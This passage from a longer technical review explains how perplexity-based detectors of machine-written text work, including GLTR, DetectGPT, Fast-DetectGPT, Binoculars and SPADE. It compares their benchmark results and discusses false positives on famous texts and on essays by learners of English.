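Some machine text is less predictable to GPT-2 than human text. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compares models that convert machine-written text into a human style. Mistral-7B's output had a GPT-2 perplexity of 9.03, far below the 23.69 of the human reference text. But the output of two versions of BART, an older and smaller design, scored 26.69 and 27.15, slightly above the human text.

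### Human and model answers to the same questions

A comparison is more informative when people and models have answered the same questions. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) makes such a comparison while studying why models often learn more from model-written solutions than from human ones. It uses five datasets with human solutions: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition algebra (from MATH), common-sense questions with explanations (ECQA), and two sets of short programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval). GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new answers, and two smaller post-trained models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat, scored them. The table gives average perplexities, with a dash where no score is listed.

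| Dataset | Mistral scores people | Mistral scores GPT-4 | Mistral scores Claude | Llama scores people | Llama scores GPT-4 | Llama scores Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.54 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 3.27 | 2.30 | 2.04 |
| MATH algebra | 5.83 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 5.15 | 2.59 | 2.33 |
| ECQA | 51.3 | 6.35 | 4.02 | 11.96 | 5.33 | 3.51 |
| MBPP | 7.78 | 3.42 | – | 4.74 | 3.33 | – |
| HumanEval | 5.69 | 4.71 | – | 5.75 | 4.33 | – |

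In every row, both scorers assigned lower perplexity to text from the other companies' models than to human text. The difference ranges from less than a fifth on HumanEval to a factor of nearly 13 on ECQA, both for Mistral. Ren and colleagues attribute the high perplexity of human text on ECQA to the greater variety of ways to explain a common-sense answer.

Part of the gap comes from models spelling out more of their reasoning than people do. On ECQA, the human explanations averaged 74 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 177. When an answer states every step, the earlier tokens make many of the later ones easy to predict. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work step by step, its ECQA answers grew to 325 tokens and their perplexity under Mistral fell from 6.35 to 4.66.

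Rewriting experiments on GSM8K suggest that explicit steps matter more than word choice. When GPT-4 recast the human solutions as explicit steps, keeping the original words where possible, perplexity under Mistral fell from 4.54 to 2.67, most of the way to that of GPT-4's own answers. When GPT-4 instead restated the solutions in its own words without changing their logic, perplexity rose to 4.77 under Mistral and from 3.27 to 3.65 under Llama. One possible reason is that GSM8K's human solutions contain calculator notes that print each sum twice, so the second copy is easy to predict. However, Claude's restatements scored lower than the originals, at 2.90 under Mistral and 2.30 under Llama, and GPT-4's restatements also scored lower on algebra and ECQA.

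Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 paraphrase its own GSM8K answers, then kept the higher-perplexity version of each. These answers averaged 5.58 under Mistral, above the human solutions. Selecting for high perplexity raises the average, but GPT-4 can evidently write correct-looking mathematics that has higher perplexity under another model than a person's does.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, examined the similarity between models' writing by asking Llama3-8b-Instruct which of two summaries or continuations it had written. When they cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from a person's, but could barely tell it from that of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. Its own text also had much lower perplexity than human text in all four datasets, though its answers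 showed no consistent relation to perplexity. It may have struggled to tell its own text from other models' partly because a small model is a limited judge.

### How alike different models' responses are

In the largest study of similarity between models, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the meanings of responses rather than their perplexity. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

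Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

But a similarity of 0.7 is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues compared it only with pairs of responses to different requests, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will exceed that. Using responses from 43 of the original study's models, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and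 time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level the original study used to show convergence. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the responses carried no trace of which model wrote them. The models are therefore alike but far from interchangeable.

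Neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of their paid contributors' submissions were machine-written. In their own sample of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of responses compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, and without human responses it is unclear whether the models use it more than people do.

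Embeddings are also indirect evidence about perplexity, because two paraphrases can have nearly the same embedding while sharing few words, and a scorer that expects one wording may give the other a low probability. Ren and colleagues' scores are more direct evidence about the KL term, because a large divergence between the models would have raised them.

### What regenerated articles lose

If models concentrate on common choices, their text should contain fewer of the unusual constructions that people sometimes use. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) tested this by asking post-trained Llama and Mistral models to continue Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words and news stories from the first 180. For a forum of simple explanations, the models received only the question. The human collections contained 6.4 million Wikipedia articles and about 600,000 texts from each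 of the other sources.

Ju and colleagues then compared reading level and four measures of sentence structure. The regenerated text varied less than the human text on nearly all of them. The human scores for reading level, variety of phrase types and one kind of branching in sentences had a long tail of unusually complex cases, which shrank in the regenerated text. The tail for depth of sentence structure mostly remained, however, and on the forum the spread in depth stayed about the same.

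The loss of variety is not simply a shift to easier writing, because the average reading level rose in the regenerated Wikipedia articles, although it fell in the forum answers. Length can't explain it either. Longer texts tend to have more uniform averages, and the regenerated Wikipedia articles were longer than the originals, but the regenerated forum answers were much shorter than the originals and still varied less in reading level.

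These measure grammar and readability, so they don't show that perplexity fell, although fewer rare constructions would normally make text easier for a scorer to predict. Ju and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show how much variety the base models had already lost.

### The newest models

Evidence on the models of 2026 is scarcer and less direct. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, then measured style rather than perplexity. The rewrites kept most of the meaning. GPT-5.4's versions stayed closest to the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.90. Claude's averaged 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of texts averaged only 0.22.

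The three models, each from a different company, changed the stories in the same direction on all 13 features of style that van Nuenen measured, though by considerably different amounts. They used fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and function words such as "the" and "of", but longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them.

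### Where the similarity comes from

Two models that both predict human English well must make fairly similar predictions, even if they were trained on different documents, because both are close to the same target. If a model then concentrates on conventional phrasing, any competent model of English will give its text high probability.

Shared training data may also make models more alike, but this is still conjecture. Ren and colleagues suggest overlapping pretraining data as a possible cause, and also raise the hypothesis that different AI models converge on similar internal representations. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on text that other models wrote, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details private. Ackerman and Panickssery point instead to similarities in preference training. All three teams compared finished models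 that differ in data, size and tuning, so their results cannot separate these explanations. A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and have them score one another's text.

Fortier and colleagues' experiments suggest that instruction tuning brings out tendencies the base model already acquired in pretraining. If so, two companies' models could end up with similar tendencies even if they were tuned on entirely different examples.

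## How detectors turn predictability into a score

A detector can exploit the similarity between models, whatever its cause. The simplest kind flags a text as machine-written if its perplexity is low enough, or equivalently if its average log-probability is high enough. Researchers still use this as a baseline. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, includes a version with Llama 3 8B as the scoring model.

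A single perplexity cut-off often fails because perplexity also depends on a text's subject, its genre and the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers published four methods that keep the scoring model but compare the text with what a model might have written instead. None needs training on labelled examples of human and machine writing, but someone must choose a threshold for all except the first.

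### GLTR: showing each word's rank

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) leaves a person to judge whether a machine wrote the text. The tool runs the text through a small version of GPT-2 and computes each token's probability, its rank among the possible next tokens, and the entropy of the model's prediction. The probability and rank show whether the writer chose a token the model rated as likely. The entropy measures how uncertain the prediction was.

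The tool then colours each word by its rank. Words among the model's ten most likely choices are green, the rest of the top 100 are yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 are red, and all others are purple. Graphs above the text summarise the three measurements, and hovering over a word shows the model's top five choices. Human prose usually contains more red and purple, so text that is almost entirely green and yellow was probably written by a machine.

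Gehrmann and colleagues tested these measurements on 50 documents from each of six sources. The machine sources were GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 restricted to its 40 most likely tokens, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for reporting local sports and elections. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. A simple classifier that used only average probability reached an AUC of 0.71, but the result varied widely with the sources in the test. The classifier reached 0.87 when it used the share of words in each colour band. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the machine texts did.

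In the human study, 35 students on a university language-processing course judged five texts without the colours and then five with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2%, barely better than guessing, to 72.3%. The coloured texts always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice and the tutorial may explain some of the improvement. Students also noticed habits that the colours don't measure, such as one GPT-2 sample's repetition of the name Pérez where a person would sometimes have written "he".

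GLTR depends on the generator favouring likely words. All the GPT-2 text in these tests was generated with a lowered temperature or truncated sampling, settings like those that pushed perplexity below the human level in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment. Sampling more of the unlikely tokens would add red and purple words, although Gehrmann and colleagues note that this makes the text less coherent. A hidden prompt also changes the ranks, and GLTR cannot correct for this.

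### DetectGPT: comparing a passage with its rewrites

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. If a model wrote the passage, changing a few words should usually lower the probability that model assigns to it. If a person wrote it, the changes may raise or lower the probability.

The method begins by hiding random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone. T5, a model built to fill gaps in text, supplies replacements, and the program repeats this to get about 100 rewrites. The model suspected of writing the passage then scores the original, x, and every rewrite, x̃. With p for that model's probabilities, the basic score is:

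d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃) over the rewrites

DetectGPT measures a passage's log-probability under a language model and subtracts the average log-probability of slightly altered rewrites of the passage. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities, which typically raises AUC by about 0.02. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program flags the passage as machine-written.

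Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −500, and its rewrites average −520 with a standard deviation of 8. Its score is 20/8, or 2.5. A human passage at −560 whose rewrites average −561, with the same standard deviation, scores about 0.1. A machine passage on a strange subject might have a log-probability of −600, lower than the human passage's, but it still scores 2.5 if its rewrites average −620 with the same standard deviation.

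Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a measure of curvature. If log-probability is the height of a landscape in which similar passages are neighbours, machine text tends to sit near a local peak, where most small changes lower its log-probability. They show that when the rewrites scatter evenly around the original, the average drop approximates minus half the sum of the landscape's second derivatives. A passage can be higher than its neighbours and still be far from the highest peak, so this is compatible with the finding that models almost never write their most probable text.

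The cross-entropy identity suggests another explanation for the drop. T5's replacement words come from a different distribution than the scoring model's, so the scoring model's average surprisal on them includes a KL term that is absent for its own words. In a human passage, the original words also come from a different distribution, so replacing them should matter less. The replacements have to be plausible, because random words would lower the probability of almost any passage, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Larger versions of T5 gave better detection, while filling the gaps with random words worked poorly.

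In the main test, five open models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), continued human texts from their first 30 tokens. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five models. Log-rank is the average logarithm of each token's rank.

| Kind of text | Log-probability | Log-rank | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
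| Stories | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

DetectGPT's best-known result is for news written by GPT-NeoX, where it scored 0.95 and the strongest earlier method scored 0.81. But on stories, log-probability alone did almost as well as DetectGPT. Truncated sampling made detection slightly easier on average, as expected if it removes surprising tokens. With top-p sampling at 0.96, log-probability's average score on news rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

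Mitchell and colleagues report that the samples in their main test were plain, yet log-probability could still distinguish them as less surprising than human text. Braverman's and Holtzman's teams found the opposite in base models, whose text was more surprising than human text. Mitchell's passages were only about a paragraph long, which left little room for drift. The human texts in that test may also have been less like the models' training data than the web pages Holtzman's team used.

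DetectGPT has two practical weaknesses. It must generate and score about a hundred rewrites of each passage. It also works best when the model that wrote the text does the scoring, which outsiders cannot arrange if the company keeps the model's probabilities private. When Mitchell and colleagues had three open models score one another's text, accuracy fell. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better at scoring other models' text than the larger GPT-J was.

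### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing surprise with expected surprise

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the rewriting. At each position, a language model already gives a probability to every possible token, so the detector can find out how surprising the alternatives would have been without generating new passages. Its score is:

score(x) = (ln p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability the passage would have if a model drew a new token at every position, each time given the original text before it. The draws are independent, so a program can take 10,000 of them with little computation, or calculate μ and σ exactly.

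One model can make the draws and another can score them. When the same model does both, μ is minus the sum of the entropies at each position, and the top of the fraction becomes:

number of tokens × (average entropy − log-perplexity)

The detector therefore measures how far, in standard deviations, the text's total surprise falls below the total expected under the model. In the earlier four-token example, a text of 100 tokens has an expected total surprise of 103.3 nats, with a standard deviation of 7.4. Text from a sampler that keeps only the top two tokens averages 76.8 nats, so it scores about 3.6. With 400 tokens, the difference quadruples but the standard deviation only doubles, so the score rises to about 7.2. This is one reason longer passages are easier to classify.

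Text sampled from all four tokens averages zero, because the average surprise of a plainly sampled token equals the entropy at its position. Human text would also average zero if people chose tokens with the same probabilities. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, human text scored close to 0, while machine text scored around 3. The machine text was therefore more predictable than plain samples from the scoring model would be, presumably because of truncation or some other sharpening.

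Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which makes a model imitate the collective habits of many writers, while an individual chooses words for their meaning. But imitation alone can't produce the difference, because text sampled directly from a model that imitated human writing perfectly would score the same as human text.

Fast-DetectGPT improved greatly on DetectGPT. On news texts from five models, it took under 4 minutes, while DetectGPT took about 22 hours, making it 340 times faster. The next table gives the AUCs. Each of the five open models scored its own texts, and GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, scored those from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

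| Method | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Bao and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of about 75%, meaning that Fast-DetectGPT closes three quarters of the gap between DetectGPT's AUC and a perfect score. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, though, DetectGPT did worse than simple log-probability, so the improvement over the best simple method was much smaller.

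Fast-DetectGPT also looks weaker when it must keep false accusations low. On stories, it caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) of 1%, but catching 89% of GPT-4's required a rate of nearly 10%. The method still depends on the choice of scoring model, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no single model covers every language and subject well.

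### Binoculars: dividing by a second model's expectations

Binoculars, the detector from Hans and colleagues, also compares actual surprise with expected surprise, but it uses two models and divides instead of subtracting. The standard version uses the base model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned counterpart, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The two models must share a tokenizer so that their predictions can be compared token by token.

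The program first computes the text's log-perplexity under the Instruct model. It then computes what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity, which is the Instruct model's average surprise at the tokens the base model would have chosen. If bᵢ(v) and cᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the base and Instruct models give to token v at position i of an n-token text, the log cross-perplexity is:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) × sum over positions i and tokens v of bᵢ(v) ln cᵢ(v)

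Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Human text scores about 1 on average, and a lower score suggests machine-written text. The denominator is a cross-entropy, so it equals the base model's average entropy plus its KL divergence from the Instruct model. If one model filled both roles, the divergence would be zero and the score would be log-perplexity divided by entropy. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts these same two quantities. In the four-token example, text from the top-two sampler would then score 0.77/1.03, or about 0.74.

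Using Falcon-7B in both roles worked nearly as well as the standard pair. When Hans and colleagues gave one of the two copies progressively more instruction tuning, detection improved almost steadily and was best with the fully tuned Instruct model.

GPT-4's paragraph about an astrophysicist capybara shows why the division helps. Its log-perplexity of 2.20 under Falcon looked human, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. The score implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0, which means GPT-4's words were less surprising than the words the base model would have chosen in the same places. DetectGPT gave the paragraph 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, and misclassified it as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimated a 49.71% chance that a machine wrote it.

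Cross-perplexity does not recover the missing prompt. The word "capybara" probably still has high surprise when it first appears, and the models' predictions may not be especially uncertain at that point. But an odd context can make both models' predictions of the following words less certain. This raises the expected surprise along with the actual surprise, so much of the effect cancels out.

Hans and colleagues argue that AUC is a poor guide to whether a detector is safe, because the worst harm comes from falsely accusing human writers. They therefore set the false-positive rate at 0.01% and measured how much machine text each method detected. The main tests used news articles, stories and student essays, and ChatGPT wrote the machine versions.

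| Kind of text | AUC, perplexity alone | AUC, Binoculars | Caught by perplexity alone | Caught by cross-perplexity alone | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.99 | 1.00 | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| Stories | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Student essays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 78% | 25% | 98% |

Binoculars caught over 90% of machine-written texts in every case, at a reported false-positive rate of 0.01%. Perplexity alone was close to perfect by AUC, so the ratio appears to help almost entirely at very low false-positive rates. The 0.01% figure is uncertain because the news set had only 2,500 human articles, and a single mistake would have meant a rate of 0.04%. A detector that makes no mistakes on 2,500 texts could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

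Changing the style of the machine text made little difference to detection. Hans and colleagues asked a Llama 2 chat model to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic-sounding words, or to write like a pirate. The pirate voice had the largest effect, raising the share of missed texts by only 1%.

Changing the version of the model could matter much more. With its fixed threshold, Binoculars caught 89.57% of the GPT-4 responses in Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and answers. When Hans and colleagues ran 129 of those prompts through the GPT-4 available in March 2024, Binoculars caught only 54 of the new responses, or 42%. It caught 125 of 129 responses from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

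### What a relative score tests

Each of these methods replaces raw perplexity with a measure of how surprising the text is relative to what a model would have written in the same place. GLTR ranks each word against the model's other options. DetectGPT compares the passage with slightly altered versions of it, Fast-DetectGPT compares its tokens with alternatives sampled from a model, and Binoculars compares them with the tokens a related model predicts. The comparison adjusts for how hard each position is to predict, so an unusual subject is less likely to make machine text look human.

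A low relative score is still evidence that a text resembles model output, not of who wrote it. Hans and colleagues describe Binoculars as predicting how likely it is that "a similar language model" could have generated the text. On this reading, it is unsurprising that some famous human texts fell on the machine side of the threshold and random tokens fell on the human side. The method did well on essays by learners of English.

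The adjustment can also discard useful evidence. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the scoring model's predictions usually had lower entropy on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 than on human text, so these models wrote contexts that were easier to continue as well as choosing likely words. Both effects lower the raw perplexity of machine text, which helps detection. Subtracting or dividing by expected surprise removes much of the effect of the easier contexts. The adjustment therefore helps most when prompts vary a lot, and could hurt when machine text is more predictable throughout.

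### How the methods compare on newer models

In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) tested nine existing detectors on tweets, product reviews, abstracts, news, essays and stories by 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models were given one or more human examples to imitate. Binoculars, the only detector that needed no training on labelled texts, had an average AUC of 0.93, close to the 0.96 of Pangram, a commercial detector trained on such texts.

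Binoculars fell further behind on a stricter measure, which counts only performance at false-positive rates up to 5% and detection rates of at least 50%. Pangram scored 76.31 out of 100, while Binoculars scored 50.72 and ranked fourth among the nine. Binoculars beat Pangram on student essays but scored zero on tweets and reviews, where it could not catch half of the machine texts without flagging more than 5% of the human ones. Short texts are especially hard for methods that average over tokens, because a few unusual words can change the result.

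Larger models were generally harder to detect than smaller ones from the same company. Thorat and Caines use Binoculars' results as a rough guide to perplexity and infer that larger models tend to write less predictably. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception, the third easiest to detect even though it was the largest model in the study whose size is public.

Trained detectors also lead in comparisons from 2026. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors by accuracy at fixed thresholds. Pangram came first with 0.982 and GPTZero second with 0.909, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were in the lower group. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught every test text from three recent frontier models and wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts. Hans and colleagues had listed an early version of GPTZero among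 detectors based on perplexity, but by 2026 GPTZero was a neural classifier trained on large collections of human and machine text.

*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) reports an even less favourable result for the refined scores. It tests several methods with the same scoring model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on two benchmarks, EvoBench and RAID. Each benchmark covers several kinds of text and several families of generating models. "Caught" is the share of machine text detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

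| Method | EvoBench AUC | EvoBench caught | RAID AUC | RAID caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.820 | 49.3% | 0.781 | 8.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.736 | 30.1% | 0.670 | 24.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.732 | 33.4% | 0.719 | 37.1% |
| Trained RoBERTa classifier | 0.887 | 63.3% | 0.846 | 49.1% |
| SPADE | 0.977 | 92.9% | 0.957 | 84.0% |

Log-probability alone had a higher AUC than either Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars on both benchmarks. At a 5% false-positive rate, it also detected more machine-written text than they did on EvoBench, but far less on RAID. Entropy alone had an AUC of about 0.75 on each benchmark, which suggests that the predictability of the context was useful evidence here. If so, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were removing some of that evidence.

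SPADE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, also uses the probabilities of an unchanged language model, but it learns from labelled examples what context to put before the text. It trains two soft prompts, which are sequences of numbers that act like words at the start of the model's input. One makes machine text more probable, and the other does the same for human text. The detector asks which of them better predicts the text in question:

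score(x) = ln p(x | machine prompt) − ln p(x | human prompt)

This method addresses the missing-prompt problem more directly than the earlier ones do. When Jiang and colleagues put an ordinary instruction, "Make this text more formal and professional:", before each text, the resulting change in log-probability separated human and machine writing better than log-probability itself did.

Results from detectors like Binoculars also depend heavily on which models do the scoring, and newer models are not necessarily better. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Binoculars on English text. The original Falcon pair had an AUC of 0.871 on RAID, while a pair built on the newer Qwen2.5-7B had an English AUC of 0.702. The poor results in Jiang and colleagues' table may therefore be partly due to their choice of Qwen3-8B.

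One remedy, used in *kNNProxy* (2026), is to adjust the scoring model's predictions so they are closer to those of the suspected source model. Binoculars with an adjusted Falcon pair reached an average AUC of 0.990 on text from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Unadjusted Fast-DetectGPT averaged only 0.596 in one of the study's tests, and scored 0.300 on text from Claude, which is worse than guessing. The improvement fits the cross-entropy identity, since the KL term is smaller when the scoring model is closer to the source model.

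Researchers are still developing methods that need no labelled text from each new generator. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) treats Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as the leading examples, but criticises them because their signal changes with the scoring model. Its method measures a text's perplexity before and after shuffling the sentences, or the words if there is only one sentence. Machine texts tend to have perplexities similar to one another before shuffling and more widely scattered afterwards. The program compares a text's two scores with patterns already measured in human and machine writing of the same kind, so it still needs sample texts from each domain. Like DetectGPT, it compares a passage with altered versions of itself, but it needs only one.

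Older methods remain useful where false positives are the main concern and the text is ordinary English prose. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles published between 2012 and 2017, before GPT models existed. Binoculars correctly classified 99.96% as human, GPTZero 99.88% and Fast-DetectGPT 97.03%. Binoculars therefore wrongly flagged roughly 7 articles and Fast-DetectGPT roughly 500. The test did not measure how much machine text the detectors would catch.

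Visokay and colleagues chose two detectors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram, to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of human text, Binoculars flagged 72.7% of RAID's fully machine-written English texts and Pangram flagged 72.0%. But RAID's machine texts come from older models, and Binoculars did much worse on other kinds of text. It flagged 34.1% of texts that people and models had written together, compared with Pangram's 94.2%, and 15.1% of machine text in other languages, compared with Pangram's 36.3%.

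Binoculars is useful partly because it makes different mistakes from the other detector. Visokay and colleagues ran both on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, treating every flag as a false positive. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, both would flag about 5,422 of the same pages by chance, and they actually flagged 5,278. When one detector wrongly flagged a human-written page, the other was therefore no more likely than usual to flag it, which makes agreement between them much stronger evidence of machine writing than a flag from either alone. Their errors were less independent on machine-written text, where each detector was somewhat more likely to miss a page that the other had missed.

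## Human texts that look machine-written, and the reverse

Human-written text can score as machine-written when the scoring model has memorised it. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and three scored below its threshold of 0.901, so it classified them as machine-written. The US Constitution scored lowest. The table gives six of the 11, with both parts of the ratio in nats.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Binoculars score | Verdict |
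|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Excerpt from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

In a memorised text, the next word is nearly always the one the model rates most probable. This resembles the eight-horse race when the favourite always wins, where the ratio of actual to expected surprise is 0.5.

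Falcon had probably not memorised the *Cosmos* excerpt, though, since its log-perplexity of 2.39 is higher even than the capybara paragraph's 2.20. The excerpt falls on the machine side because its expected surprise is higher still. "Blowin' in the Wind" is almost as predictable as the speech, but its expected surprise is also low, so it falls on the human side. A detector using log-perplexity alone would probably have flagged the song and passed the excerpt, so dividing by expected surprise corrected the error on the song but introduced one on the excerpt.

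Hans and colleagues don't consider the Constitution's score a malfunction, because a language model could easily generate that text. Labeling it machine-written could help someone looking for plagiarism, but it would mislead someone trying to remove machine text from training data.

Binoculars labels any text that scores above its threshold as human, even gibberish. Random sequences of Falcon's tokens averaged about 1.35, above the human average of about 1, so Binoculars confidently classed them as human. In the four-token example, picking all four tokens equally often gives an average surprise of 1.80 nats against an expected 1.03, a ratio of 1.74. The score rises as text becomes less like a model's output, whether or not it becomes more like a person's.

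### Essays by learners of English

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven AI-text detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

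Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made the TOEFL essays predictable. When they had ChatGPT enrich the word choice, perplexity rose and the average share of essays flagged fell to 11.77%. Having it simplify the American essays lowered their perplexity and raised the share flagged to 56.65%. Some of that rise may be correct detection, because ChatGPT had reworded the essays. But it had also reworded the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those less often than the unaided originals. Vocabulary evidently affected these detectors more than ChatGPT's involvement did.

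The two groups of writers also differed in age, task and subject. As a further check, Liang and colleagues compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.035). The researchers also note that their essay samples were small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

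Binoculars did far better on learners' writing. Hans and colleagues tested it on essays from a website where learners of English seek feedback, and it correctly classed 99.67% as human. The result was the same after grammar correction. But the study didn't use Liang's essays or include a comparison group of native speakers. Correcting grammar also leaves a limited vocabulary mostly unchanged, so the test doesn't address the cause Liang and colleagues proposed.

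Later work supports parts of both findings. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) rescored Liang's essays with a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, and found the same gap. Average log-perplexity was 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. In Czech, the gap was reversed. The 450 essays by non-native speakers averaged 3.48, compared with 3.19 for 450 essays by native schoolchildren. A smaller comparison of advanced learners with older native pupils, with 29 essays from each group, found no significant difference.

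Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammar and spelling mistakes make it less so. Czech words have many more endings to get wrong than English words, so mistakes probably matter more in Czech.

Professional editing also removes mistakes, and it appears to make text more predictable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 13 detectors to study 135,389 documents by non-native speakers before and after human editors revised them. For documents from 2018 to 2022, which were almost certainly free of ChatGPT's influence, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6%. Scores based on log-probability also moved towards the machine side, and moved further when the editing was heavier. Some trained classifiers, however, became less likely to flag the edited versions.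 Liang's vocabulary enrichment made text less predictable, so improving a text's English can either raise or lower its perplexity.

The absolute rates in this study are less informative. Park and colleagues, one of whom works for the editing company, converted every detector's score to a 0-to-1 scale and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them. Log-probability flagged 99.8% of the unedited documents, perhaps mainly because 0.5 was a poor cut-off for it. Binoculars flagged 0.0% before editing and 0.1% after, but the study included no machine-written texts, so it can't show whether Binoculars would have caught any at that cut-off.

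*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a much worse result for Binoculars. On English essays by German and Spanish speakers, its accuracy was 68.34%, compared with 71.71% for Fast-DetectGPT and 82.07% for DivEye, the detector the paper introduces. The detectors were configured on a mixture of these essays and machine text from another collection. If the machine text was hard to catch, a threshold chosen to catch it would also flag more human essays, which may explain some of the difference from Hans's result.

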